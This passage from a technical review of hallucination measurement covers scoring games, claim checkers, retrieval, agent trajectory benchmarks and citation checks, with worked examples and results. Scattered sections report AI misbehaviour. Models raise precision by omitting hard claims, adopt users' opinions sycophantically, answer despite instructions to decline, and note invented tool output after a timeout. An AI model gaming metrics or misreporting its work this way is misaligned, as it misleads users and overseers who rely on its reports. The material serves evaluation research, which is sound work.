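Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a different score. One model generates answers, and several others, the discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct. The method divides a batch of answers into two sets and calculates for each pair of discriminators and each set

D = (both accept × both reject) − (only the first accepts × only the second accepts)

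where each term is a number of answers. The payment is the product of the two values of D. Suppose two discriminators judge ten answers in each set. In the first, they both accept five, both reject three and disagree once each way, so D is 5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 14. In the second, they both accept four, both reject four and again disagree once each way, so D is 15. The payment is 14 × 15 = 210. If one discriminator accepted everything, D would be 0 in both sets and so would the payment. If one reversed all its verdicts, D would be −14 and −15, and the payment would still be 210.

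The discriminators adjust their judgments over repeated rounds to raise their scores, without changing the underlying models' weights. Chen and colleagues tested three discriminators of about 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, their majority vote after the game was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method and 62.7% for the best single discriminator before the game. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

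Like FEWL's theorem, the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes conditional independence. Here, the discriminators' judgments must be independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the discriminators process their inputs separately, but separate processing does not remove errors they share from training.

### Surrogate scoring rules

The scores above rank answers or participants, but they do not estimate how accurate a forecast is. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, aim to recover the score that a forecast would have received from an answer key. They treat another participant's report, z, as an unreliable answer key and correct for its errors. Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the scores that a forecast q would get if the claim were true or false. If z wrongly rejects true claims at rate a and wrongly accepts false ones at rate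 b, the corrected scores are

R(q, z = 1) = [(1 − b) S(q, 1) − a S(q, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

R(q, z = 0) = [(1 − a) S(q, 0) − b S(q, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true. Under a common rule, 1 minus the squared error, the model should score 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. Let a, the chance that the other participant rejects a true claim, be 0.1, and let b, the chance that it accepts a false one, be 0.3. The corrected score is then 1.06 if the other participant accepts the claim and 0.06 if it rejects it. If the claim is true, the average is 0.9 × 1.06 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.96, and if it is false, the average is 0.3 × 1.06 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.36. The other participant's errors therefore cancel out on average, although a single corrected score may be far from the right one.

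Liu and colleagues estimate a and b from how often one, two and three participants accept the same claim. They also need to know whether more than half of the claims are true, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish honest reports from reversed ones. On 14 sets of human forecasts, their method assessed accuracy better than other peer prediction methods. However, like the three-model calculation in the previous section, it assumes that errors are independent, so shared mistakes distort its results.

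### Peer prediction in training

Two papers from 2026 use related scores to train models, but neither repeats the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, with the last model seeing the earlier answers. They measured how much each earlier answer raised the probability of the last one, and used this to decide how strongly to update each model. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

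It is unclear why this works. Feng and colleagues say the method corrects answers that do not fit the final one, but their formula trains each model to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer poorly predicts the final one. They tested only mathematics, so the results do not show whether the method would reduce invented facts.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion even when its own knowledge supports a different answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on true/false questions that came with a user's opinion. For each question, the model gave 64 answers, each with a prediction of how people would answer, and the truth serum scored them against each other. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user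 gave an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The training did not use the correct answers to the questions.

When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction part of the score, sycophancy did not fall, and the model collapsed into giving the same answer every time. A simpler mechanism that uses no predictions but gives rarer answers a higher reward also reduced sycophancy, so they suspect that this extra reward matters more than the theoretical guarantee. They also note that the truth serum rewards a model for reporting its own belief, which may be wrong. This training can stop a model from abandoning a right answer under pressure, but it gives the model no incentive to drop a myth that it repeats in all 64 answers.

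## Support in retrieved evidence

Outside documents, such as web pages, court decisions or a company's own files, can expose a mistake that all the models have learned, which comparing a model's answers with each other or with other models' answers cannot do. Developers can measure errors by checking finished answers against the documents, or reduce errors by giving a model the documents before it answers. Neither method works if the documents are wrong or do not cover the question.

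### Checking an answer claim by claim

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a long answer into short claims and checks each one against a trusted source. They applied it to biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks them with Google searches instead of Wikipedia.

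Suppose an agent's profile of an imaginary supplier, Hartley Valves, includes the sentence "It opened a second factory in 2019, which doubled its output." A checker like SAFE works as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into three claims: the company has a second factory, the factory opened in 2019, and the factory doubled the company's output.
2. It makes each claim stand alone. "The factory opened in 2019" becomes "Hartley Valves' second factory opened in 2019".
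3. It searches for evidence. In SAFE, a language model writes a search query for the claim, reads the results and uses them to write the next query, for five searches in all.
4. A language model judges whether the results support the claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

Each step can introduce errors. If the sentence had begun "According to the company", a splitter that dropped those words would turn an accurate report of the company's statement into a claim that may be false. If the second step inserts the name of a different Hartley, the search will find evidence about the wrong business. The score also depends on the size of the claims. If only the date is wrong, two of the three claims above are supported and the score is 67%, but the unsplit sentence would score 0.

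*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE reads only the short snippets that the search service returns, not whole pages. It may therefore reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that no snippet shows, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. SAFE works well on encyclopedic facts, but leading models now make few mistakes on those. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, even without web search.

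### Precision and the number of facts

If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, its precision is

P = S / (S + N)

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answers, leaving out those on which it abstains.

A model can raise its precision by leaving out the claims it is least likely to get right. Suppose a profile of Hartley Valves makes 40 claims, of which 32 are supported, so its precision is 80%. A second version leaves out the company's owners, certificates and production capacity. It keeps 15 easy claims, such as the company's address and the fact that it makes valves. All 15 are supported, so its precision is 100%, but it would be much less useful to a buyer.

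LongFact's measure, F1@K, also takes into account the number of supported facts. K is the number that a reader wants. The measure combines precision with a form of recall:

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table applies the measure to the two profiles with two values of K.

| Profile | Precision | F1@K, K = 32 | F1@K, K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
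| 32 supported claims, 8 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 15 supported claims, 0 unsupported | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The evaluator has to choose how many facts the reader wants, and the ranking depends on that choice. The fuller profile scores higher if the number is 32, and the shorter one does if it is 15. The measure also gives every claim the same weight, so a model could reach 32 supported facts by listing the company's telephone numbers.

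Fan and colleagues try to reduce this problem by checking five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so that longer answers don't contribute more claims. This makes models easier to compare, but models still gain by leaving out hard claims. A random sample has, on average, the same share of unsupported claims as the whole answer, so the shorter profile would still get a perfect score.

### Supported, true and correctly cited

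An evaluator can ask three separate questions about a claim: whether it is true, whether any page supports it, and whether the cited page supports it. The table shows four cases where the answers differ.

| Claim and citation | True? | Does any page support it? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former minister is still in office; the cited page is out of date | No | Yes | Yes |
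| A factory opened in 2019; the cited page copied a mistaken press release | No | Yes | Yes |
| PGGB is genomics software; the citation is to the film guild's website | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hartley Valves has never recalled a product; the citation is to its home page | Yes | No | No |

The outdated page is a variant of an example in Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A passage that names the previous holder of an office gives the right answer to who held it according to the document, but the wrong answer to who holds it today. A checker therefore needs the user's intended question and both the text and the date of the page.

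Copied pages make weak evidence look strong. If ten trade websites repeat a press release that says a factory opened in 2019, the ten pages are no better evidence than the press release alone. Huang makes the same point about treating repeated passages as corroboration, and describes ASTUTE RAG, a method that keeps each passage labeled with its source. In an experiment Huang reports, keeping the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. Labels can show that several passages share an origin, but a model still has to work out which origin to trust.

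Whether a wrong citation matters depends on what the reader needs. SAFE runs its own searches, so it could find a genomics page and accept the PGGB claim despite the bad citation. A checker that opens the cited page would reject the claim. The bad citation matters little to someone who only wants to know what PGGB means, but a lawyer who has to cite a precedent in court needs the citation to be correct.

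A citation can also point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, a chatbot cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the chatbot gives its details correctly, but according to the paper, the reference answers "should not change over time". A checker that confirmed only the paper's existence would miss the error.

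The recall claim is hard to support because companies rarely document events that never happened. A checker with only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported", will treat this true claim like a false one. The labels that Obeso and colleagues used to train their probes had the same problem. A third verdict for insufficient evidence would let a developer send such claims to a person instead of deleting them.

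### Retrieval before answering

Grounding means basing an answer on supplied documents instead of on what the model learned in training. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software divides a collection of documents into passages, finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question, and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Chatbots that search the web work similarly, with the web as the collection.

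Retrieval works very well for short questions whose answers are easy to find. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so there is little room left for improvement.

Huang divides the process into three decisions: what evidence to look for, which source to trust, and which of the available passages to use. A mistake in any of them can lead to the same wrong answer. A developer can find out which decision failed by changing the passages and asking again. If the model answers correctly when given a verified passage, the error was in the search. If moving that passage elsewhere in the prompt changes the answer, the model is not using its evidence reliably. Replacing the passage with a plausible false one shows how readily the model accepts a bad source. Studies that Huang reviews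 found models highly receptive to a coherent false account when it was the only outside information they received.

Making a model rely more on its documents can therefore make it less accurate. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods in Huang's review, has the model predict the next token twice, once with the passage and once without. If p₊ is the probability of a token with the passage and p₋ its probability without, the method chooses tokens by a score of the form

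a log p₊ − b log p₋

where a and b are weights. Suppose the passage is the mistaken press release about the factory. With the passage, the model gives "2019" a probability of 0.6 and "2017", the correct year, 0.3. Without it, the model gives "2019" a probability of 0.1 and "2017" 0.5. With a = 2 and b = 1, the scores make "2019" 20 times as likely as "2017", up from twice as likely. If the press release had been right and the model's memory wrong, the same calculation would have corrected the error. The method strengthens whatever the passage adds, whether or not it is true.

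Retrieval can also come after the model has written a draft. RARR searches for evidence on the draft's claims and rewrites those that the evidence does not support. This preserves the parts of the answer that were already right, although Huang notes that a well-supported edit can change the original sentence's intended meaning. Developers can also use the verdicts on claims as training rewards.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

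A company that buys a retrieval product usually expects it to answer from the company's documents or to decline. If the documents lack the answer, the model may answer from what it learned in training instead. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested how often this happens. In August 2026 they gave three commercial products 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA, asking each question three times. They had collected one web document per question and uploaded the same 1,000 documents to each product. They found that for 18 questions the document did not contain the answer, and kept these questions to test whether the products would decline.

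| Product | Answered although the document lacked the answer (54 tries) | Wrong answers among these | Abstained, all questions | Correct when it answered, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 53 (98.1%) | 20 | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 3 | 11.1% | 97.5% |

The products were about equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly in how often they declined. Gemini's product almost never declined and was correct on 96.8% of all questions, the highest of the three, so a buyer who compared only that figure would have chosen it. A scoring rule that deducts points for wrong answers can change the ranking.

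Do Rosario and colleagues count every answer to the 18 questions as a violation, even when it is correct. This is reasonable for a product that is supposed to use only the buyer's documents, but the correct answers are not factual hallucinations. Gemini's product was wrong on 20 of 54 tries (37%), compared with 11% for OpenAI's and 6% for CustomGPT.ai's. The questions were about public facts, many of which the models had learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned the terms of a private contract, so Do Rosario and colleagues expect more invented answers about private documents, which they did not test.

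All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest violation rate. They disclose this and have released their records so that others can recalculate the results. If anything, their prompts favored the competitors. They instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but not CustomGPT.ai's, because its platform does not accept such an instruction with each question. Google's product, Gemini, answered 53 times out of 54 despite the instruction to decline.

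OpenAI's product and CustomGPT.ai's differed by one question out of eighteen, which is too little to separate them, but eighteen questions are enough to separate both from Gemini's. The Gemini result applies to the configuration tested, which used one of Google's smaller, faster models with its reasoning at the lowest setting.

Retrieval made a much larger difference than the choice of product. Without documents, the model behind OpenAI's product answered about 56% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 2 to 3% for the three products. The conditions were unusually favorable because someone had already found a relevant document for nearly every question.

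Declining can also leave answerable questions unanswered. CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times on questions whose answers were in its documents, about 10% of its attempts at them. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no source. The product seems to decline when its search returns nothing, which prevents guessing but means it gives no answer whenever the search fails. The same rule would have had almost no effect on Gemini's product, whose search returned passages for practically every question. A system that always retrieves the closest passages must also check whether they contain the answer.

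Having a source also did not indicate that an answer was right. Excluding the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with citations, and Gemini's gave 70, all with passages attached.

### HalluHard

The products in that test used a prepared collection to answer short questions. HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests long answers in conversations where the model must find and cite its own sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 about legal cases, 250 about research papers, 250 about medical guidelines and 200 about programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from little-known papers with 5 to 30.

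After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. This happens twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the first three subjects, an automatic judge grades the answers claim by claim. It extracts claims that come with a reference and runs up to five rounds of searches on each. Unlike SAFE, it can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, and it opens full web pages and PDFs. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and then checks whether the reference exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail.

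Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge assesses each answer as a whole. An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains even one invented package, import or function call. For example, a model might call "pandas.read_jsonl", which the Python library pandas does not have.

To test HalluHard's judge, two postgraduate students labeled just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours. The students agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time. The judge agreed with their joint labels on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The judge matched the labels on only about seven more claims than SAFE did, so this is modest evidence that reading whole pages helps.

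The judge is cheap enough for routine use. Its searches for the ten answers cost about $0.11. At that price, searches for the 8,000 daily claims in the supplier profiles would cost about $7 a day, although the language model that reads the results would cost more.

Fan and colleagues tested models available in late 2025 and early 2026. To limit costs, they used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 programming questions. The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

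| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search lowered the average rate substantially for both models. The rates rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on programming, but by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The averages are hard to interpret because they combine shares of claims with shares of whole programming answers.

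HalluHard defines a hallucination as a statement that is not grounded in a source, so a true claim with a wrong citation counts as one. Its rates therefore measure how often a reader who followed a citation would fail to find what the model said was there. Without search, Claude had to cite papers and guidelines from memory, so the 60% rate does not mean that 60% of what it wrote was false. The rates also include the judge's mistakes.

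On the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail both checks.

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. Part of the reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model may then cite a paper after seeing only its title or a summary, and make up the details. Claude had a lower rate of unsupported claims than GPT-5.2. Much of that difference is probably because Claude cited encyclopedias more often, which may be easier for the models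 to read, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. A specialist might still prefer the research papers.

More reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning turned off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude's rate stayed near 45% at all three settings tested, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Longer answers with more citations give a model more chances to make mistakes.

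Between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn on the subjects that required citations, but they fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there became narrower.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment on when models abstain, using 350 short questions. Some questions concerned invented artworks and papers, and others concerned real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title resembles nothing the model has learned, while an obscure one has left enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess. If a system searches only when the model would otherwise abstain, it will fail to search on many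 of the obscure questions, for which it most needs a source.

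## Errors along an agent's path

Claim checkers such as HalluHard's judge examine finished answers. An agent also writes plans, search queries and notes before it answers, and each step builds on earlier ones. If a note contains a falsehood, the agent can reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong answer.

Suppose a buyer asks an agent, "How much did Hartley Valves' output grow in the two years after it opened its second factory? Use audited figures only." The factory opened in 2017. The table shows the agent's trajectory.

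| Step | What could go wrong | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The plan omits "audited figures only" | Compare the plan with the question |
| Reading | A page says the board approved the factory in 2016 and opened it in 2017, and the agent notes 2016 as the opening year | Compare the note with the page |
| Using a tool | A database request times out, and the agent writes down an output of 40,000 valves anyway | Compare the note with the tool's log |
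| Calculating | The agent divides the increase by the later year's output instead of the earlier year's | Repeat the calculation |
| Shortening notes | "Estimated output" becomes "output" | Compare the new note with the old one |
| Reporting | The report cites a page that does not contain the figure | Read the cited page |

After noting 2016 as the opening year, the agent might look up the correct output for 2016 and 2018 and calculate the growth correctly. A checker that saw only the final report would find both figures supported and, if the report did not mention the opening year, would see nothing wrong. If the agent had instead copied 2019 from a mistaken press release, even comparing the note with the page would not reveal the error, and the checker would need an independent source to find it.

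### How errors compound

If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, a run of n steps is free of errors with probability pⁿ. When p is 98%, that probability is 67% for 20 steps and 13% for 100 steps.

Neither condition holds for real agents. Errors are not independent, because a false note makes later errors more likely. Suppose each false note leads to three more errors, so that errors come in groups of four. At the same average rate of 2% per step, a 20-step run still contains 0.4 errors on average, but at least 90% of runs contain none, compared with 67% if errors were independent. The remaining runs contain several errors each.

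Agents also correct many of their errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people label the wrong steps in 50 failed trajectories and found 381 errors, nearly eight per trajectory. Each trajectory had one critical error, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331 errors, while 31% persisted to the end. The remaining 7%, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used, stayed uncorrected but did no harm.

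If the critical errors count as unrepaired, the agents repaired 54% of all their errors. At that rate, the 20-step run would end without an unrepaired error about 83% of the time. The sample left out successful runs, which probably contain more repairs.

An agent can reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 trajectories from agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experts labeled a step as an error only if it contained a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer. They did not count failed searches or mistakes from which the agent recovered. Even so, 37% of successful runs contained an error. Error rates were much higher when agents made decisions or wrote the final answer than when they searched, so a single figure such as 98% cannot apply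 to every step.

### DeepHalluBench

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built DeepHalluBench, a benchmark that checks the whole trajectories of deep research agents. These agents repeatedly plan, search the web and summarize what they find before writing a report. A program splits the question into separate requirements, the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims, then looks for four categories of error.

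| Category | What goes wrong | What the program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The sources do not support a claim | Each claim with the pages the agent retrieved |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieves relevant passages but does not use them | The passages it used with those it ignored |
| Intent | The plan departs from the question or ignores part of it | Each action with the question |
| Propagation | An action relies on an earlier hallucinated claim | Each action with earlier findings |

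These checks compare the agent's plans with the user's question and its summaries with the retrieved pages, so they don't require a reference report. For example, if a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent searches for jobs of any kind, the program can detect the missing restriction without knowing which jobs exist.

To check a claim, the program selects the five most relevant passages from the pages that should support it. A small entailment model accepts the claim if it is more than 99% confident, and an LLM judge decides the other cases. If the cited page does not support a claim in the final report, the program searches everything else the agent retrieved. It classifies the claim as a misattribution if it finds support there and as a fabrication otherwise. Notes can contain inferences that no page states, so the program accepts those that follow from earlier supported claims.

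The noise score is more complicated. The program groups passages by topic and ranks the groups by relevance to the question. The penalty for ignoring a group is

size × number of less relevant groups that the agent used / rank

If an agent ignores a group of three passages ranked second but uses four less relevant groups, the penalty is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The program adds up the penalties and divides the sum by an estimate of the worst possible total.

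Only some of these errors are factual hallucinations. An agent can ignore a useful passage without making a false claim, and a "fabricated" claim may be true even if no retrieved page supports it.

Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the benchmark's 100 questions from existing benchmarks because those questions caused the most errors in two open-source agents, so the results do not show how often agents fail in ordinary use. They tested five commercial agents and an open-source one from Salesforce. Grok's interface did not show its plans.

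| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score (0 to 100) | Actions departing from the question | Requirements ignored | Actions based on earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 27.6 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 31.5 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 39.1 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 23.5 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
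| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 48.1 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 9.9 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

The agents fabricated or misattributed between 22 and 32% of their claims, and none did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent followed the question's requirements most closely but fabricated more claims than most of the others.

### Questions with no answer

The other 25 questions have no answer. Zhan and colleagues made each one by changing one detail of an answerable question, then spent about 30 minutes checking it by hand. One original question asks for a university founded between 2000 and 2003 that celebrated the tenth anniversary of its foreign campus between 2020 and 2023. Changing "tenth" to "fiftieth" makes this impossible. Other changes are harder to verify. One question describes a musician who quoted a Columbia University alumnus in an interview, and the altered version changes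 the university to the University of Idaho. To confirm that the altered question has no answer, someone has to rule out every other musician.

Each agent tried these questions, and 25 difficult answerable ones, twice. An answer counted as correct if either attempt was right.

| Agent | Correct, answerable | Correct, no answer exists | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 6% |
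| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 24% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 36% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 40% |

An agent that always replied "no answer exists" would score 50% overall, more than any of the six agents did. Salesforce's agent came close to doing this, rejecting 80% of all questions and 80% of the impossible ones, which implies that it rejected answerable questions just as often. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can recognize an impossible question.

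### Early mistakes and repeated evidence

Few planned actions relied on earlier hallucinations. Zhan and colleagues also traced links between false claims, but could do so for only three agents. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the trajectory. But the program links two false claims if one entails the other, so an agent that merely repeats a false note can appear to have made a chain of errors. Qi and colleagues avoid this by grouping repetitions of the same mistake.

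Agents also relied more on the pages they found early, even when later ones were more relevant. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups, compared with 74% of the large ones. This preference for repeated information is risky when the pages repeating it are copies of each other.

### How far to trust the automatic verdicts

Zhan and colleagues report that their claim checker was right on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and 87.3% of those in SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. The FEVER result is less impressive than it looks because the entailment model's training data included FEVER.

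For the other checks, two people reviewed 20 trajectories containing about 8,800 claims and actions. Their kappa of 0.83 measures how well they agreed with each other, not with the program. They first found discrepancies in 71% of the claims and actions they reviewed. After the researchers revised the program's prompts, the figure fell to 46% in the second round and 4% in the third. The researchers appear to have used the same trajectories in every round, so the program may do worse on new ones. The program also received the top rating, which allows at most five minor discrepancies per trajectory, but a 4% rate would mean about 18 in a typical trajectory of 440 claims and actions. The program is useful for finding errors to inspect, but differences of a few points between agents may not be real.

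### Missing sources and sources that do not support a claim

A program can often detect a missing source by trying to open the link, but checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the page.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether linked pages exist. Their program requested each page and recorded whether the server returned an error or failed to respond. It did not count pages that refused access, since many sites block automated visitors. For each dead link, it searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers classified the link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

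Across ten models and agents, 3 to 13% of links were hallucinated and 5 to 18% did not open. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model or agent | Links tested | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
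| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The two research agents together had a link hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the search models. The study therefore does not show that research agents in general hallucinate links more often than search models.

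Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates lower bounds, but their method can also overcount, because it classifies a link as hallucinated if the real page disappeared before the archive saved it.

They then gave three models a tool that performs these checks and let them replace bad links before answering. On 435 questions, the share of links that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but often proposed the same bad links again, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

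The larger models' success is real but somewhat overstated. The tool could not classify about 20% of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, and a check with a real browser suggested that 11% of such links were dead, which would add about two percentage points to the share of broken links. The study also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably hallucinated, which is inconsistent with only 0.6% being broken.

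A working link may not support the claim it is cited for, as HalluHard showed. If an agent replaces a link to an invented page about the Hartley factory with a link to the company's home page, the tool will accept the new link even if the home page does not mention the factory.

### Finding the first wrong step

To fix an agent, developers need to know where a run first went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 trajectories, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of these trajectories ended in a wrong answer. People labeled the step responsible for each wrong answer. Although they had the correct answers, they initially agreed on the step only 78% of the time.

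Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found the faulty step in 41.1% of the wrong trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool errors, which include skipping a necessary tool or giving it the wrong input, were the hardest to find. The five commercial models found only 11.6% of them on average. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40% on trajectories of up to five steps to 24% on those with eleven or more. Showing GPT-5 one step at a time instead of the whole trajectory raised its overall accuracy from 33% to 43%, but used more than three times as many tokens. These trajectories were harder than average because Liu and colleagues excluded any on which four LLM judges fully agreed.

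Without an answer key, a developer also has to find out which trajectories failed. GPT-5 correctly judged whether the agent had failed in 70.6% of the trajectories, while labeling every trajectory a failure would have been correct for 64%.

Wang and colleagues improved the search for errors by tracking claims. Their method, DRIFT, records where each claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it and which later steps use it. A model then judges whether the evidence in the trajectory directly supports the claim, weakly supports it, contradicts it or is missing. In the Hartley example, DRIFT would record the claimed opening year, 2016, find that the page contradicts it, and mark the later steps that used it. A search for "Hartley Valves 2016" would not count as an error by itself, because the agent might only be testing a possibility.

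On 1,000 trajectories, DRIFT found the first error 20 to 24% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for the same or similar models with a plain prompt. It was much better at finding at least some of the affected steps. Finding some of them is often enough to warn a user, but a developer who corrects only a later step leaves the original error in place.

The method of Qi and colleagues tracks whether the agent later repairs each error. It found the exact critical step in an average of 34% of trajectories across seven sets of failed trajectories, but in only 24% of coding trajectories, which averaged 120 steps. When the researchers turned these diagnoses into advice and reran the failed tasks, success improved by 10.8% on average. However, the method can only be used on runs already known to have failed.

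### Penalizing errors that matter

Some errors do little harm, while others make a whole document unusable. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses this distinction to score legal work by agents. The benchmark has 120 private tasks, and according to Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, each task comes with a closed set of documents. Three LLM judges grade the work against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares the work with the documents. A material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero, while minor errors do not affect it.

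In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 93.8% of the criteria, averaged 0.06 material hallucinations per task, and scored 15.0%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 had the top score, which was only 20.8% mainly because a judge gives credit only when the work passes every criterion. That model averaged 0.03 per task, so material hallucinations can have made it fail at most about 3% of the tasks.

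### When agents correct the experts

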